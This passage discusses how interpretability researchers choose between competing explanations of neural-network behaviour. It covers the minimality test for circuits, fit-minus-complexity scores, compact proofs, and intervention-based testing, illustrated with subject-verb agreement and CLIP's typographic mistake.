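A stricter test, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call minimality, solves this. A component v belongs in a circuit C if there is some set K of the other components for which

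|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large, where F measures how well the circuit performs. With K as stepwise reasoning, removing recall as well makes the answer fail, so recall counts. Stepwise reasoning counts for the same reason. The test is expensive, because in a circuit of 20 components each one has 524,288 possible sets K. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that researchers can't always satisfy minimality together with two other requirements, that the circuit behave like the model and that it leave out nothing important.

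Even a complete set of tests wouldn't always settle how finely to divide the components. For example, moving the model's state from Monday to Tuesday changes its answer to "Two days from Monday is", whether we describe this as changing the value of one representation or as replacing one representation with another.

### Fit minus a penalty

Akaike's criterion and description length both set the complexity of an explanation against its fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a similar score:

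score(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E).

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is called hard to vary if no small change to it would raise its score.

Suppose we measure both terms in bits, and the subject explanation is 5 bits more complex than the nearest-noun explanation. Suppose also that, on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", the subject explanation gives each of the model's actual choices a probability of 0.9, and the nearest-noun explanation gives it 0.1. Each phrase then favours the subject explanation by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so two phrases outweigh the 5-bit penalty. Before anyone had tested such phrases, the score would have favoured the nearest-noun explanation.

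The main objection is that k(E) also depends on how we choose to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures, which may rank explanations differently: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. But if that number is larger than the difference in program length between two explanations, the switch can reverse their order.

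One reply is that a fixed number of bits matters less as evidence accumulates, since enough data will outweigh any reasonable penalty when the explanations make different predictions. But if they make the same predictions about everything we can test, only the penalty separates them, and the ranking again depends on the language.

Complexity penalties also don't always identify the model that predicts best. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with data from a cubic curve, which has terms up to x³. A fitted cubic and a fitted curve with terms up to x¹⁰⁰⁰ both predicted well, but one with terms up to x²⁰ predicted badly. The procedure that fits such large models seems to favour smooth solutions without being set up to do so, and a count of parameters would not capture this preference.

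Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a method that avoids counting entities, called compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher bound, a proof that takes less computation, or both. Computation is a more definite measure than the number of features, but researchers still have to weigh it against the strength of the bound. They also don't yet know how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

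### Interventions without counting

The most radical response is to stop ranking explanations by simplicity and instead test them by changing the network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into functional parts and systematically manipulating them. A part can be any structure that serves a function, including a distributed representation, so researchers don't need to agree on a basic unit before they start.

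Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. A method that highlighted the label as important didn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict, and nobody had to know how many representations CLIP contains.

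Several explanations can fit the results of interventions, as they did for the small network that computed XOR. Anyone can also protect a failed explanation by adding an exception for each result that contradicts it. Without some preference for simplicity, it isn't clear what would be wrong with that.

If several explanations pass every test, we can suspend judgement until someone finds a test that separates them. The preference that rules out exceptions needn't involve counting. Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony by components, which favours models with fewer parts, from parsimony by constraints, which favours models that allow fewer patterns in the data. A model can be parsimonious in the second sense but not the first. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, posits many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

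An explanation that gains an exception after every failure rules out almost no results, which counts against it however few representations it posits. The explanation that the model matches the verb to its subject rules out more, because it predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and would fail if the model gave "is" a higher probability. We can prefer this explanation for that reason, and test it by changing what the model represents about the subject, without deciding whether "plural" is one representation or five.
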